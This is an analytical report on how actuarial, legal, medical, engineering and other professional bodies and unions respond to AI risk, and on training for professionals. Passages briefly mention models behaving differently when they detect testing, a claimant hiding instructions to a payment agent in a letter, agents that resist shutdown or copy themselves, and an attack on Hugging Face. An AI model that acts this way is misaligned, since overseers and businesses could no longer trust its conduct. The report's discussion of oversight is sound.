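Bean and Hall also asked which two risks would do the most damage together. If people had picked at random from the 136 possible pairs of the 17 risks, AI would have appeared in about 12% of their choices, but it appeared in 33% of the senior group's first choices. AI was most often paired with cyber events and financial volatility. This question is closer to the worry about catastrophe than the main ranking is, because it concerns one failure setting off another.

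AI's first place is also less of a change than it looks, because the category replaced "disruptive technology", which had already come first in the middle of 2023 and again in 2024, as Hall explained in The Actuary's *The Risks Reshaping 2026*. Li, in *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey*, sensibly advises actuaries to treat a single year's results as a measure of sentiment, not a forecast. The January survey came six months before the Hugging Face incident, so the next one should be more informative.

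Climate change dropped out of the top five for the first time in years. Hall thinks this is partly because insurers have become better at modelling it, but he also mentions a "finite pool of worry", the idea that people stop worrying about one threat when another gets their attention. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this among newspaper readers. The survey can't show whether it happened here, because respondents had to pick a single greatest risk. If a few became more worried about AI, climate change could lose votes without anyone worrying less about it.

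Bean and Hall state that their conclusions are not an official position of either society.

A members' article in *Insights*, the Society of Actuaries' magazine, shows how actuaries tend to move from catastrophic AI risk to everyday business risk. Liu and Young open with the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, partly because of AI. They then discuss software outages, insecure code, customers' trust and staff who use AI tools without permission. In one study they cite, software changes written by AI had about 11 problems each, compared with about six for changes written by people. Their advice is useful for an insurer but has little to do with catastrophic risk. They want actuaries to ask software vendors how they govern AI-generated code and whether developers review every change. If an actuary's own organisation writes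 software, they also want the actuary to find out how much of the code AI writes and who is accountable when it fails.

### A conference session on extinction

In May 2024 the IFoA, the UK's actuarial body, included a session on human extinction in its general insurance conference. The IFoA's *Introduction to AI extinction risk (x-risk)* (2024) recommends the session to any actuary wondering about AI risks and ethics at work. In *AI : X-Risk*, the speakers, Byrne and Davis (2024), treated extinction much as they might treat an insurance risk. They drew a tree that divides possible futures by whether humanity survives, then by whether AI or people bring about the outcome. They put illustrative probabilities on the branches and drew similar trees for climate change and a meteor strike so that the audience could compare the risks.

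Their slides also contain a simple model of how fast AI might improve itself:

Rate of improvement = effort put into improvement ÷ difficulty of improving further

The effort grows as the system becomes more intelligent, because the system does some of the work. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, but if the difficulty rises with intelligence because the easy improvements come first, growth settles to a steady amount each year. The first version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the speakers drew on a critique by Sebastian Benthall for the second.

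A system that starts at a level of 1 and at first improves by 0.1 a year would reach about 148 after 50 years if the difficulty of improving it stayed constant, but only 6 if the difficulty rose in proportion to its level. Progress starts at the same speed in both cases, so an observer could not tell from early progress alone which case applied.

Byrne and Davis also showed a forecast from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Its users put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 60% if artificial general intelligence arrived between 2025 and 2029, but 6% if it arrived between 2060 and 2099. Actuaries normally check estimates against past claims, but there are none for this risk. Putting such guesses on a tree as percentages can make them look more reliable than they are.

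The speakers' advice was modest. They suggested that actuaries use models responsibly, read critically, compare AI with other risks and use what influence they have, for instance through IFoA research. In the meantime, they advised concentrating on shorter-term problems such as malicious use and discrimination. The slides include a statement that every claim is the speakers' own. The session shows that a professional body will give members a platform to discuss extinction, but this falls well short of endorsing the warning.

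### Other work by actuarial bodies

The IFoA's analysis of wider risks mostly concerns finance. The IFoA has submitted evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into AI in financial services (IFoA's *Treasury Committee*). In May 2026 it published a report with the London Foundation for Banking and Finance, an educational charity (summarised in IFoA's *Financial services must confront ‘uncomfortable tensions’ in the Gen AI era*, 2026). Of the senior practitioners and observers surveyed, 70% agreed that AI was among the greatest risks to their sector over the next five years. Respondents were most concerned about cyber threats, misleading outputs and gaps in knowledge.

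That report's most important idea is that a decision can be sensible for one firm and dangerous for the whole system. If 20 banks all choose the same fraud-detection model because it is the most accurate, each bank is better off than before. But if an update makes the model miss a certain kind of fraud, all 20 miss it on the same day. Keyur Patel, who wrote the report, also warns that having a "human in the loop" does not guarantee human control, because someone who approves hundreds of decisions an hour may not be checking any of them. People who fear losing control of AI have much the same worry about far more capable systems.

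The Actuarial Association of Europe has been more concerned with how the law treats actuaries' own models. In an interview for *Addressing AI Risk in the Industry* (Baker, 2026), Claudio Senatore Reso, vice chair of the association's working group on data and AI, explained that the European Union's AI Act defines AI so broadly that it could cover statistical models insurers have used for 30 or 40 years, such as those that estimate how a driver's age affects the chance of a claim. European actuaries object to an extra layer of regulation on these models. Their objection is fair, because the models are far simpler than a chatbot and other laws already cover them. It is also a request for less regulation, which shows that a profession's involvement in AI policy can serve its own members.

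Senatore Reso said that existing codes of conduct deal with many of the issues AI raises, but that the profession should strengthen them. He added that AI changes so fast that a guideline might be out of date within a week. His association has also published a paper on explainability, which is how well someone can account for a model's output.

American actuaries likewise rely mainly on rules they already had. Hulme writes in *Professionalism in the Age of AI* that no US actuarial standard is devoted to AI, but that the standards on modelling, data quality, risk classification and communication cover many of the problems. The American Academy of Actuaries has added a discussion paper on generative AI. Under one standard, actuaries should have a basic understanding of any model they use. That is harder with a large language model, because the actuary may not know what data it learned from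 or how it reached an answer. Tim Geddes, who sits on the profession's disciplinary board, points out that actuaries can assess a colleague's work by talking to the colleague, and will need some equivalent for AI.

Tricia Matson, the Academy's president, asked ChatGPT which standards would apply if she used AI to set prices. It listed five and also recommended the code of conduct. She called this "not a bad answer" to start with and then validate, which is roughly how members should use AI under the guidance.

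Other actuarial bodies have published similar material:

- The International Actuarial Association's *IAA releases three new papers to support responsible AI in actuarial practice* announces papers meant to help actuaries manage the risks of designing and using AI systems. One is on governance and another on testing.
- The Actuaries Institute's *Considerations for AI adoption* (2026), from Australia, suggests questions that members could ask about AI, including about its supply chain.

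The international association has also drafted a paper called *A Framework for Considering AI Risk*, and Canadian actuaries sent the association three pages of comments in March 2026, according to the Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Advice Statement to the International Actuarial Association* (2026). The table leaves out this draft and events with mixed programmes, such as the IFoA's symposium of September 2026. One speaker specialises in turning AI agents into tools for underwriters and claims teams, and another supervises insurers for the Bank of England's regulatory arm and belongs to an IFoA working party on ethics (IFoA's *AI and Emerging Technologies Symposium*).

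### Lawyers

The American Bar Association took up AI more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2019 its policy-making body passed a resolution on AI in the practice of law, which urged courts and lawyers to address bias, transparency and the oversight of AI and its vendors, according to LawNext's *ABA Votes to Urge Legal Profession to Address Emerging Legal and Ethical* (2019).

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tools well enough to use them competently, protect clients' secrets, check the output and charge fairly. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes instructing a tool to draft a document can bill for that time and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours that drafting by hand would have taken.

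The association's Resolution 604, adopted in February 2023, goes further than any of this. It urges organisations that design or deploy AI to keep their systems under human authority, oversight and control, and to be accountable for the harm they cause. Campaigners worried about loss of control could endorse it, but the association cannot discipline software companies.

The association also set up a task force on AI in May 2023, the month of the one-sentence statement on extinction. According to Canadian Lawyer's *American Bar Association’s AI Task Force concludes work with new report*, the task force produced annual reports in 2024 and 2025, a book, webinars and a survey on legal education. It covered the "societal challenges" of AI as well as efficiency and client service. It finished at the end of the 2024–25 bar year, about a year before the Hugging Face incident, which would have given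 lawyers much more to discuss.

The American Bar Association can influence legislation without taking a position on catastrophic risk. ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs* describes panels and meetings where the association's experts educate members of Congress about AI. A lawyer who explained how courts would assign blame when an AI agent breaks into a computer system could be useful to both supporters and opponents of a bill.

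The Canadian Bar Association has focused on AI in legal practice. In February 2026 its members passed a resolution that names confidentiality, biased algorithms and weaker oversight by lawyers as risks (Canadian Bar Association, *AI’s Impact on the Legal Profession*, 2026). The resolution commits the association to developing guidelines and competency frameworks, and to advocating for clear AI governance, but only to support responsible and innovative uses "in the legal profession".

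The Law Society of England and Wales has a guide to generative AI for solicitors, and in 2024 the International Bar Association published a report on how AI is changing legal work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which can discipline solicitors, has warned them not to rely on generative AI without human oversight. The guide, the report and the warning are all about lawyers' own use of AI.

### Doctors

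In May 2023 five doctors and public health specialists, including Frederik Federspiel and Ruth Mitchell, published the medical profession's best-known warning about AI in BMJ Global Health. Their article, *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, described three ways people could misuse AI. Governments and companies could use it to monitor and manipulate people, armies could use it in autonomous weapons, and employers could use it to replace workers on a huge scale. They treated self-improving artificial general intelligence as a separate threat to humanity's existence and called for a moratorium on developing it until effective regulation was in place.

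Some of the article's authors belonged to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which linked it directly to the earlier campaign. Part of their argument also fits the rule that professionals should speak about consequences in their own field, since doctors know a lot about how unemployment damages health. But they have no special knowledge of whether a machine can improve itself without limit, and on that point the article relies on other people's arguments.

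The table omits the article because it was not an official statement by doctors. The British Medical Association owns the journal's publisher, but the journal's editors are independent and the authors wrote on their own behalf.

Medical associations have since concentrated on AI in healthcare. In November 2023, the American Medical Association published principles on oversight, transparency, doctors' liability and health insurers' use of AI to decide claims. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to emphasise that AI should assist doctors, not replace them. The British Medical Association published its own principles in 2024. Both associations took official positions on nuclear war in the 1980s, but searches found no equivalent from either on catastrophic risk from AI.

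### Engineers and computing professionals

IEEE, a worldwide association of electrical and electronics engineers, some of whom build AI, discussed catastrophic risk early, in drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its long guide to the ethics of autonomous systems. The drafts, published in 2016 and 2017, had a chapter on the safety of general and superintelligent AI, but they gave the views of volunteer committees, not of IEEE itself. The final edition, published in 2019 shortly before AI systems became much more capable, left the chapter out.

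Since 2018, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has expected its members, under its code of ethics, to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. However, a computer scientist can leave the ACM and keep working. In June 2023, its US policy committee published principles for generative AI, under which no high-risk system should operate without adequate safeguards. The principles could apply to a frontier model as well as a medical chatbot, but they don't identify which systems might threaten a whole society.

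The bodies for engineers who design bridges and buildings had done less by late 2025. In *AI Readiness Across the Professions and What it Means for Insurers*, a comparison of several British professions written for a law firm that advises insurers, McArdle and Benz (2025) found no formal AI standard from the Institution of Civil Engineers and no specific guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers. An engineer who uses AI to check a beam still has to meet the ordinary standard of care, but would have to work out alone how that standard applies to the tool.

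### Surveyors

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone furthest in turning advice into rules. McArdle and Benz call it the first professional body to issue a binding global standard on responsible AI use. The standard, which took effect on 9 March 2026, requires members and RICS-regulated firms to have AI governance policies, keep a register of AI risks, record the checks they make before adopting a system, and tell clients when they use AI.

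Suppose a surveyor uses an AI tool to value a house for a mortgage lender. Before buying the tool, the firm has to investigate it and keep a record. It then has to enter the risk of a wrong valuation in its register and tell the lender that AI was involved. If the tool values a £300,000 house at £340,000, the surveyor is still personally accountable. If these requirements were only voluntary guidance, the firm could skip most of these steps without breaking a rule.

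The standard is much weaker against errors that many firms share. If most surveyors in a country bought the same tool and it overvalued flats by 10%, each firm could still have a complete register, and each surveyor could find the tool's figures plausible because they matched other recent valuations. Lenders would hold thousands of mortgages on overvalued flats. Someone would have to compare results across firms to notice the error, as the IFoA's report on finance implies.

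Neighbouring professions have mostly published advice. The Royal Institute of British Architects found that 59% of practices use AI and encourages them to write their own policies. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales has guidance on using AI ethically, including how to keep a record an auditor can follow. McArdle and Benz conclude that every professional body they looked at holds the professional accountable for work done with AI. These rules do not apply to the company that trained the model.

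### Unions and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Trade unions have been readier than professional bodies to support limits on AI developers. The *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute and its allies drew up at workshops and finalised after a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, has 33 principles (34 in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), which seems to be a miscount). Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, names three labour organisations among its supporters at the launch on 4 March:

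- SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and other performers.
- The American Federation of Teachers.
- The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest US federation of unions.

The principles most relevant to catastrophe include the same conditional ban on developing superintelligence that the institute's signatories had called for in October 2025. They would also require powerful systems to have an off-switch and bar developers from building AI that copies itself, improves itself autonomously, resists shutdown or controls weapons of mass destruction. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties.

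Most of the other principles cover different matters, such as children, privacy, monopolies, addictive chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. Signatories say only that they agree with the "spirit" of the list. A union could therefore sign mainly to protect jobs, which makes its signature weak evidence that its leaders, let alone its members, fear extinction.

The unions' other statements suggest that work is their main concern. SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI* reports that the AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers, opposes AI surveillance and unjust layoffs in its own principles and calls for human oversight of employment decisions. The federation and its tech institute also joined a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, urging Congress to act on AI for the sake of workers and communities. The Future of Life Institute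 signed that letter too, so it and the unions have supported each other.

In April 2026 union leaders appeared with Bernie Sanders to criticise "AI oligarchs". Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, called the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). The event was about machines replacing workers, although someone worried about superintelligence could have made the same criticism.

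None of the 42 organisations whose logos appear at the top of the declaration's website licenses a profession. The declaration is not binding, so a teacher whose union signed it can disagree with every principle and keep teaching. RICS, by contrast, can discipline chartered surveyors who ignore its rules.

Unions can make rules about AI by negotiating them with employers. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA won terms that require studios to get actors' consent, and pay them, before using AI to replicate their image. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* that every agreement the union has negotiated includes AI protections. In Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026), he calls collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate the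 technology. He has an interest in saying so, but Congress had passed no comparable protection for actors by then.

These agreements apply only to employers that sign them. An actor can enforce one against a studio that copies her face, but it gives her no say in how a frontier developer trains or tests a model.

Professional regulators could use one part of the declaration fairly directly. It says that AI systems working in fields such as health, finance, law or therapy must meet the duties that human professionals owe their clients, including informed consent and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A regulator can't remove a chatbot from its register, but it could forbid its members to offer clients an AI adviser unless someone has checked that the adviser discloses, for example, any commission its maker earns on the products it recommends.

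## What training exists for working professionals, and does it change practice?

The surveyors' standard works only if surveyors know what belongs in a register of AI risks. Professionals usually learn this through continuing professional development (CPD), and most CPD on AI deals with everyday problems, such as choosing tools, protecting clients' confidential information and catching invented citations. A few programmes also teach how developers train and test frontier models and how those tests can mislead, and the best documented of these are for lawyers.

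### Ordinary CPD on AI

Some lawyers have embarrassed themselves by giving courts material that AI made up, which has given the profession a reason to study AI. By June 2026, people had identified more than 1,000 US cases in which a lawyer or litigant had done this, according to National Law Review's *The Law School Deans Driving AI Innovation in Legal Education* (2026). A language model produces text that is likely to follow from what came before, and citations have a very regular form, so a model can easily produce a convincing name, court and year for a case that doesn't exist. Lawyers can catch these errors by looking up every citation in a legal database. Continuing professional development (CPD) can teach that in an hour, but it won't reach people who represent themselves.

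Tumbridge and Peake (2026), in *Digital Explainer*, quote a speech by the senior English judge Sir Colin Birss, who pointed out that AI systems "will not answer the same question in the same way every time". A lawyer who tests a tool once on a familiar question and gets the right answer has therefore learned little about whether the next answer will be right. A UK tribunal has also warned that lawyers who use AI may lose legal professional privilege, which protects their communications with clients from disclosure to opponents. In May 2026 the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, updated its guidance to warn against putting client documents into "open source" AI tools and so into the public domain. The term is a little misleading, because documents put into an open-source model on a barrister's own computer need not leave it, while a public chatbot may store them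 whether or not its code is open source.

Courses for practising lawyers mostly cover this ground and the law around it:

- The University of California's law school in San Francisco runs a week-long certificate on how AI systems work, governance, intellectual property, privacy and the risks of deploying AI (UC Law SF's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* (2026)).
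- Stanford Law School's *AI Strategy for Legal Leaders* costs $1,200 and is for legal executives who already use tools like ChatGPT.
- ERA's *Basics of Artificial Intelligence for Legal Professionals* is a European seminar for people who work in criminal justice. It covers machine learning, crimes that people commit with AI, the use of AI in investigations, and deepfakes.

William Fisher, who chairs a Harvard programme on AI and law, says in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI and Law Professional Learning Program Debuts* (2025) that many courses cover how law firms will operate and compete, while his covers how AI is changing the law itself in fields such as health, privacy and torts. Studying torts brings lawyers closer to the catastrophic risks, because tort law helps decide who pays when an AI agent damages a stranger's property. A lawyer could still finish any of these courses without learning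 that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Many lawyers get no AI training. Mondaq's *Takeaways From UC Berkeley Law AI Institute* repeats figures that its writer heard at a 2026 event: 54% of law firms have no AI training and no plans for any, 43% have no formal AI policy and no plans for one, and only 9% have a written policy that they enforce. The writer gives no source, so the figures are a rough indication at best. New recruits may soon know more about AI than their supervisors. Case Western Reserve University and Mississippi Christian University both require first-year law students to earn an AI certificate, and two other US law schools, Suffolk and UNLV, require AI coursework.

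### A legal duty to train staff

European employers have had another reason to pay for training. From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act applied to organisations that develop AI systems (providers) or use them in their work (deployers). They had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff and others operating AI on their behalf had a sufficient level of AI literacy. What counted as sufficient depended on what those people already knew, how they used the system and whom it affected.

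An insurer might have 400 claims handlers who use a chatbot to summarise letters, and a team of six who run an agent that can approve payments. An hour of training on errors and confidentiality might be enough for the handlers. The team of six would need to know much more, for example that a claimant could hide instructions to the agent in a letter.

The EU AI Act defines AI literacy broadly enough to include awareness of the "possible harm" AI can cause, so a course could fit the definition with or without covering loss of control. Employers did not have to set an exam or obtain certificates, and the European Commission said that an internal record of the training would do. A company could therefore do the minimum by showing everyone a short video and recording their names. The Act also sets no specific fine for breaking the literacy requirement in Article 4.

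In November 2025 the Commission proposed weakening the duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Employers would no longer have to ensure that staff were AI-literate, but the Commission and national governments would have to encourage them to do so. Europe's data protection authorities objected and wanted employers to keep the duty. Parliament and the member states negotiated changes to the Commission's draft before the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Employers' current obligations are in the amended Article 4, and neither the 2024 wording nor the Commission's proposal is a safe guide to them.

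Training on the rest of the Act remains in demand. The International Bar Association's *Readiness for the EU AI Act across Europe* announces a webinar, limited to 1,000 registrants, on the technical and legal steps organisations need to take.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" give lawyers a more direct reason to study catastrophe. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The official code of practice names loss of control among the risks to assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A lawyer who advises on these rules has to understand what a developer's risk assessment can establish.

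### The Cambridge Forum

LawAI's *Cambridge Forum on Law and AI* describes a five-day meeting, mainly about these rules, at Downing College, Cambridge, in August 2025. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) is a research organisation that also runs fellowships. About 50 lawyers, law students and academics attended talks and discussed how to apply the rules, how to write new ones that would not soon be out of date, and how existing institutions could enforce them. Participants could present their working papers in short talks. LawAI covered eligible travel costs, including flights, accommodation and meals.

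Practising lawyers were welcome, but LawAI's stated aim was to help current and future legal scholars build careers in research, analysis and policymaking. LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*, held from 15 to 18 July, also aimed to develop scholars. A solicitor who wants to negotiate better contracts might learn a lot at either event, but sending lawyers back to practice was not the main aim of either.

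### The European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law

In September 2026, ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, and EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI systems, held a five-day seminar in East Sussex, England, for people like that solicitor. The participants were 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions. Katalina Hernandez, who helped lead the seminar, explains in *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (2026) that the organisers wanted people who were already responsible for legal, compliance or risk work in their organisations and had little or no previous contact with AI safety or effective altruism.

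The teaching covered how a frontier model is trained, then evaluations, then agents and safeguards. It tied each stage to questions from participants' own work, such as what to buy, how to assess a risk and where a vendor's safety claims fail. An invented case shows why this order makes sense for a lawyer. A bank wants an agent to answer customers' complaints and pay small refunds, and its lawyer is reading the vendor's draft contract.

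1. **Training.** The draft promises that the agent "will act in accordance with the bank's instructions". Given how developers train models, nobody can guarantee this. The lawyer asks what the vendor will do, and how fast, when the agent departs from its instructions.
2. **Evaluations.** The vendor says that testers found no harmful behaviour. They may not have looked very hard, so the lawyer asks how long they had, whether they tried to provoke the agent, and whether it had access to a payment system at the time.
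3. **Agents.** An agent that can pay one refund of £50 can also pay 10,000 of them. The lawyer adds a daily limit on the total, and requires the vendor to keep a log of every action so that the bank can later prove what happened.
4. **Safeguards.** The draft refers to "industry-standard safeguards". The lawyer now knows that this could mean training the model to refuse certain requests, a separate filter that screens what goes in and out, a person who watches for odd behaviour, or some mixture. The lawyer asks for a list, and for the name of someone who can switch the agent off at night.

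None of these questions requires mathematics, but a lawyer who hadn't seen the whole sequence might ask only the third, because spending limits are familiar from contracts with human agents.

Hernandez chose experienced people partly because of what she learned building a "responsible AI" programme at a joint venture of Accenture, the consulting firm. She found profit-driven companies hard to steer, but she thinks people inside them can change practice in ways that build on one another. She also thinks Europe has influence because it is a very large market. EquiStamp might gain if more customers demanded evaluations, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

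The seminar's link to live work also has a source in *AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners*, written before the seminar. In it, EquiStamp's head of legal recalls studying law in London among part-time students who already worked on real cases. When those students answered from experience, teachers told them their answers were wrong for the exam. A barrister who stood in for one teacher was reprimanded for teaching from his own cases and a practitioner's handbook.

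As evidence of who needs the training, the post also cites a 2025 survey in which privacy teams and legal teams each held 22% of AI governance positions, compared with 17% for IT. Where privacy teams were in charge, 67% were confident about complying with the EU's AI Act, compared with 36% where IT was in charge. That gap may mean that privacy teams are better prepared, or that IT staff have a clearer idea of what could go wrong. Lack of understanding of the technology was a problem for 49%.

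### What readers objected to

In comments under that article, readers criticized the general argument for training practitioners. Their criticisms apply to the seminar only to the extent that it relies on the same argument.

One reader thought that implementing a law is mainly the job of regulators and courts. He gave the example of a 2019 EU regulation on how online platforms treat their business users, writing that few companies know it exists and even fewer comply. But training and enforcement can help each other, since a regulator's threat of a fine gives in-house lawyers an argument to use with the board.

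Another objection concerned the seminar's design. A commenter said that experienced professionals often want to apply their usual methods to AI safety straight away, when the field needs people willing to rethink those methods from the ground up. He cited Richard Ngo, who designed BlueDot's early curriculum and has argued that people who acted before they understood the problem may have done harm overall. The organisers had instead adapted AI safety to concepts that lawyers already use. This probably works well for contracts, where notice, liability and audit still apply. It is riskier for loss of control, because a lawyer who treats a misaligned agent like a careless employee may assume that a warning or a penalty will improve its behaviour.

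The longest argument was about suing AI companies. The same commenter feared that lawsuits make developers defensive and focused on ticking boxes rather than on whether a system will remain safe as it becomes more capable. He also doubted that lawsuits would hurt such wealthy companies much. Others replied that lawsuits would mainly damage a company's reputation, that cases over suicides had led to conversations with policymakers, and that the injured families had no other way to get redress.

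Even the sceptic had come to see lawyers as somewhat more useful after recent incidents, mostly because of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. Training could make a visible difference here, because a lawyer who has never heard of a red-team log is unlikely to ask for one, and a developer has no reason to volunteer it.

### The Law-a-thon

Hernandez had earlier helped to organise the *AI Safety Law-a-thon*, held in London and online on 25–26 October 2025. Each team was to pair a lawyer with a technical AI safety researcher. The event's page describes challenges modelled on real disputes, such as who is responsible for a harm when several companies contributed to the product, and what happens when a large technology company's contract terms do not hold under EU law.

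Pairing a researcher with a lawyer makes sense because each has knowledge the other needs. Suppose a developer makes a model, a second company adapts it for recruitment, and an employer uses it to reject applicants unlawfully. The researcher can suggest running the same applications through both versions to find out whether the fault was already in the original model. The lawyer knows which contract or statute makes that result matter, and who would have to prove it.

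A panel of outside experts was to comment on the teams' legal strategies and technical risk assessments. Before the event, one reader with a legal background worried that there was no public reading list and that the weekend might become a pleasant social occasion that got little done. The organisers said they sent preparatory materials to confirmed participants. According to the event page, 140 people attended, which shows that the idea appealed to many people, including busy professionals. The teams' work would be a more useful record, because outsiders could use it to judge whether a lawyer and a researcher find problems that two lawyers would miss.

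### Superintelligence on a bar association's programme

The American Bar Association scheduled its AI and Robotics National Institute for 12–13 October 2026 at Santa Clara University's law school in California. The institute's chair announced the programme in Legal 500's *American Bar Association AI & Robotics National Institute* (2026). In mid-June, a month before the Hugging Face incident, he had begun planning a panel on rogue AI agents and the harm that superintelligence might cause in later decades. After Coxon resigned on 8 September, the chair changed the panel "to meet the moment" and added the attack on Hugging Face. He also intended to discuss recursive self-improvement and present legal and policy options.

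Other sessions were closer to lawyers' daily work. One covered who is liable when AI agents do harm, and another was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary AI crisis step by step. A keynote was to cover Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and how companies and governments can defend themselves against swarms of agents. The programme also included AI in courtrooms, company mergers, intellectual property, the entertainment business and household robots.

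Lawyers could earn up to ten hours of continuing legal education credit, including an hour of ethics, but the chair attached that credit to 12 "other sessions". A lawyer could therefore earn all ten hours without attending the superintelligence panel, which may not have counted towards them. Legal 500 dates the announcement 24 November, six weeks after the event, although the text describes only plans. The announcement is good evidence that a large legal body had put superintelligence on an official programme, but it does not show how many people came, what the panel concluded or whether anyone did anything differently afterwards.

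### Officials and journalists

Thirty-five California policymakers spent 6 December 2024 at Stanford with AI scholars, according to Stanford University's *Stanford experts lead first-of-its-kind AI boot camp for policymakers* (2025). The university's AI institute co-hosted the visit and also held a boot camp for legislative aides in 2024.

A day is short, but aides need only to notice when a bill's wording covers more or less than its sponsor thinks, not to train a model. An aide who has heard a biologist and an AI researcher discuss narrow but dangerous systems is more likely to notice that the American bill to ban superintelligence could cover those systems, and to ask whether the sponsor intended that.

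A 2022 US law requires the White House budget office to provide AI training for federal staff who buy and manage technology. The law lists discrimination and privacy among the risks to cover but doesn't mention loss of control. Officials who learn to question a vendor's claims could still use that skill on any system.

At least two programmes train journalists to cover AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, teaches reporters how AI works and pays for early-career journalists to work in established newsrooms. The Pulitzer Center, which funds reporting on under-covered subjects, trains journalists around the world to investigate AI, mainly its present effects on people. Open Philanthropy, which supports BlueDot, has also funded Tarbell. Readers could reasonably want to know about that funding when a Tarbell fellow writes about catastrophic risk, just as they would if the money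 came from a technology company.

Medicine, engineering, insurance and emergency planning have no well-known programme of similar depth on catastrophic AI risk. A hospital or city council may have held a workshop without publicising it, and actuaries at least had the 2024 conference session on extinction. The gap is most surprising in emergency planning, because planners would have to respond to a disaster whatever its cause. They already use tabletop exercises for floods and epidemics. A similar exercise could start with hospital bookings, card payments and the phone network all failing on the same morning, when nobody knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent is responsible.

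### What organisers count

Organisers of AI safety training for professionals have mostly published how many people wanted to come, how many came and whether they enjoyed it.

| Programme | What the organisers report | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellowships (LawAI) | 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638; average score of 9.6 for willingness to recommend its EU law fellowship | Demand and satisfaction |
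| Bootcamp for operations staff (BlueDot) | 86% five-star ratings | Satisfaction |
| Law-a-thon | 140 people went | Attendance |
| European Seminar | 19 people from 12 jurisdictions | Attendance |

The LawAI figures come from its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Applications rose to 9.5 times their earlier level, which is strong evidence of interest but not of good teaching. In May 2025, BlueDot held its bootcamp to prepare people who run offices, budgets and hiring for jobs at AI safety organisations. BlueDot counted it as a success that participants felt motivated to apply. The bootcamp was meant to help people change careers, whereas CPD is supposed to change how they do the job they already have.

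Participants' satisfaction is a weak guide to whether training changes practice. A lawyer may love five days in the countryside with interesting colleagues, then return to contract work that leaves no room for anything new. Lawyers may also resent a dull hour on invented citations but check every citation from then on.

### The medical evidence

Medicine has much better evidence, because doctors have had to take continuing professional development courses for decades and researchers can use patients' records to see what doctors do afterwards. In a typical trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors or clinics get the training, then compare how often each group follows a recommended practice, such as prescribing the right drug.

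In 2021, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, published a review of continuing education meetings and workshops. The review, led by Louise Forsetlund, included 215 studies with more than 28,000 health professionals. Compared with no training, the meetings raised compliance with the desired practice by about 6.8 percentage points and improved patient outcomes by about 3.3 points. The reviewers had moderate confidence in both estimates. The 2009 edition, with 81 trials, found a median improvement in compliance of 6 points, with half of the results between about 2 and 16.

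If doctors carried out a recommended check for 50 of every 100 patients before a training course, they might carry it out for 57 afterwards. That gain is worthwhile when the course is cheap and there are many patients, but 43 patients would still miss the check even though their doctors had been told to do it.

In the 2009 review, meetings that mixed lectures with discussion or practice produced a median gain of 13.6 points, compared with 6.9 for lectures alone and 3 for interactive sessions alone. There was no apparent gain for complex behaviour. The comparisons are between different trials, so something else about the courses could explain the differences.

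If lawyers are like doctors, ordinary CPD should work best for simple habits such as looking up citations. The bank's lawyer has a much harder task. She has to recognise a weak safety claim, think of a better clause, persuade her managers that it is worth a delay, and get the vendor to accept it, whereas a doctor can change a prescription alone. But the seminar gives professionals five residential days together, far more than most of the medical trials offered, so it could easily have a larger effect than an average CPD meeting.

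Doctors' courses also have the advantage that the practices they recommend usually have evidence behind them. Nobody has yet shown that companies with a particular contract clause have fewer accidents with AI agents, so even a long seminar that changed every participant's contracts might not make anyone safer.

### What 19 people can establish

Hernandez published her account on 3 October, within about a month of the seminar, and few participants could have finished negotiating a new contract by then. If the organisers ask all 19 again in the spring and 15 report changing something in their work, the resulting 79% would sound impressive.

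With so few people, chance matters a great deal. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson method, is:

Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 15/19, n = 19 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 57% to 91%. If the 19 were a random sample of similar professionals, the true share who would report a change after such a seminar could plausibly lie anywhere in that range. But the organisers selected them from people willing to spend five days on the subject, so the share among ordinary company lawyers could be lower still.

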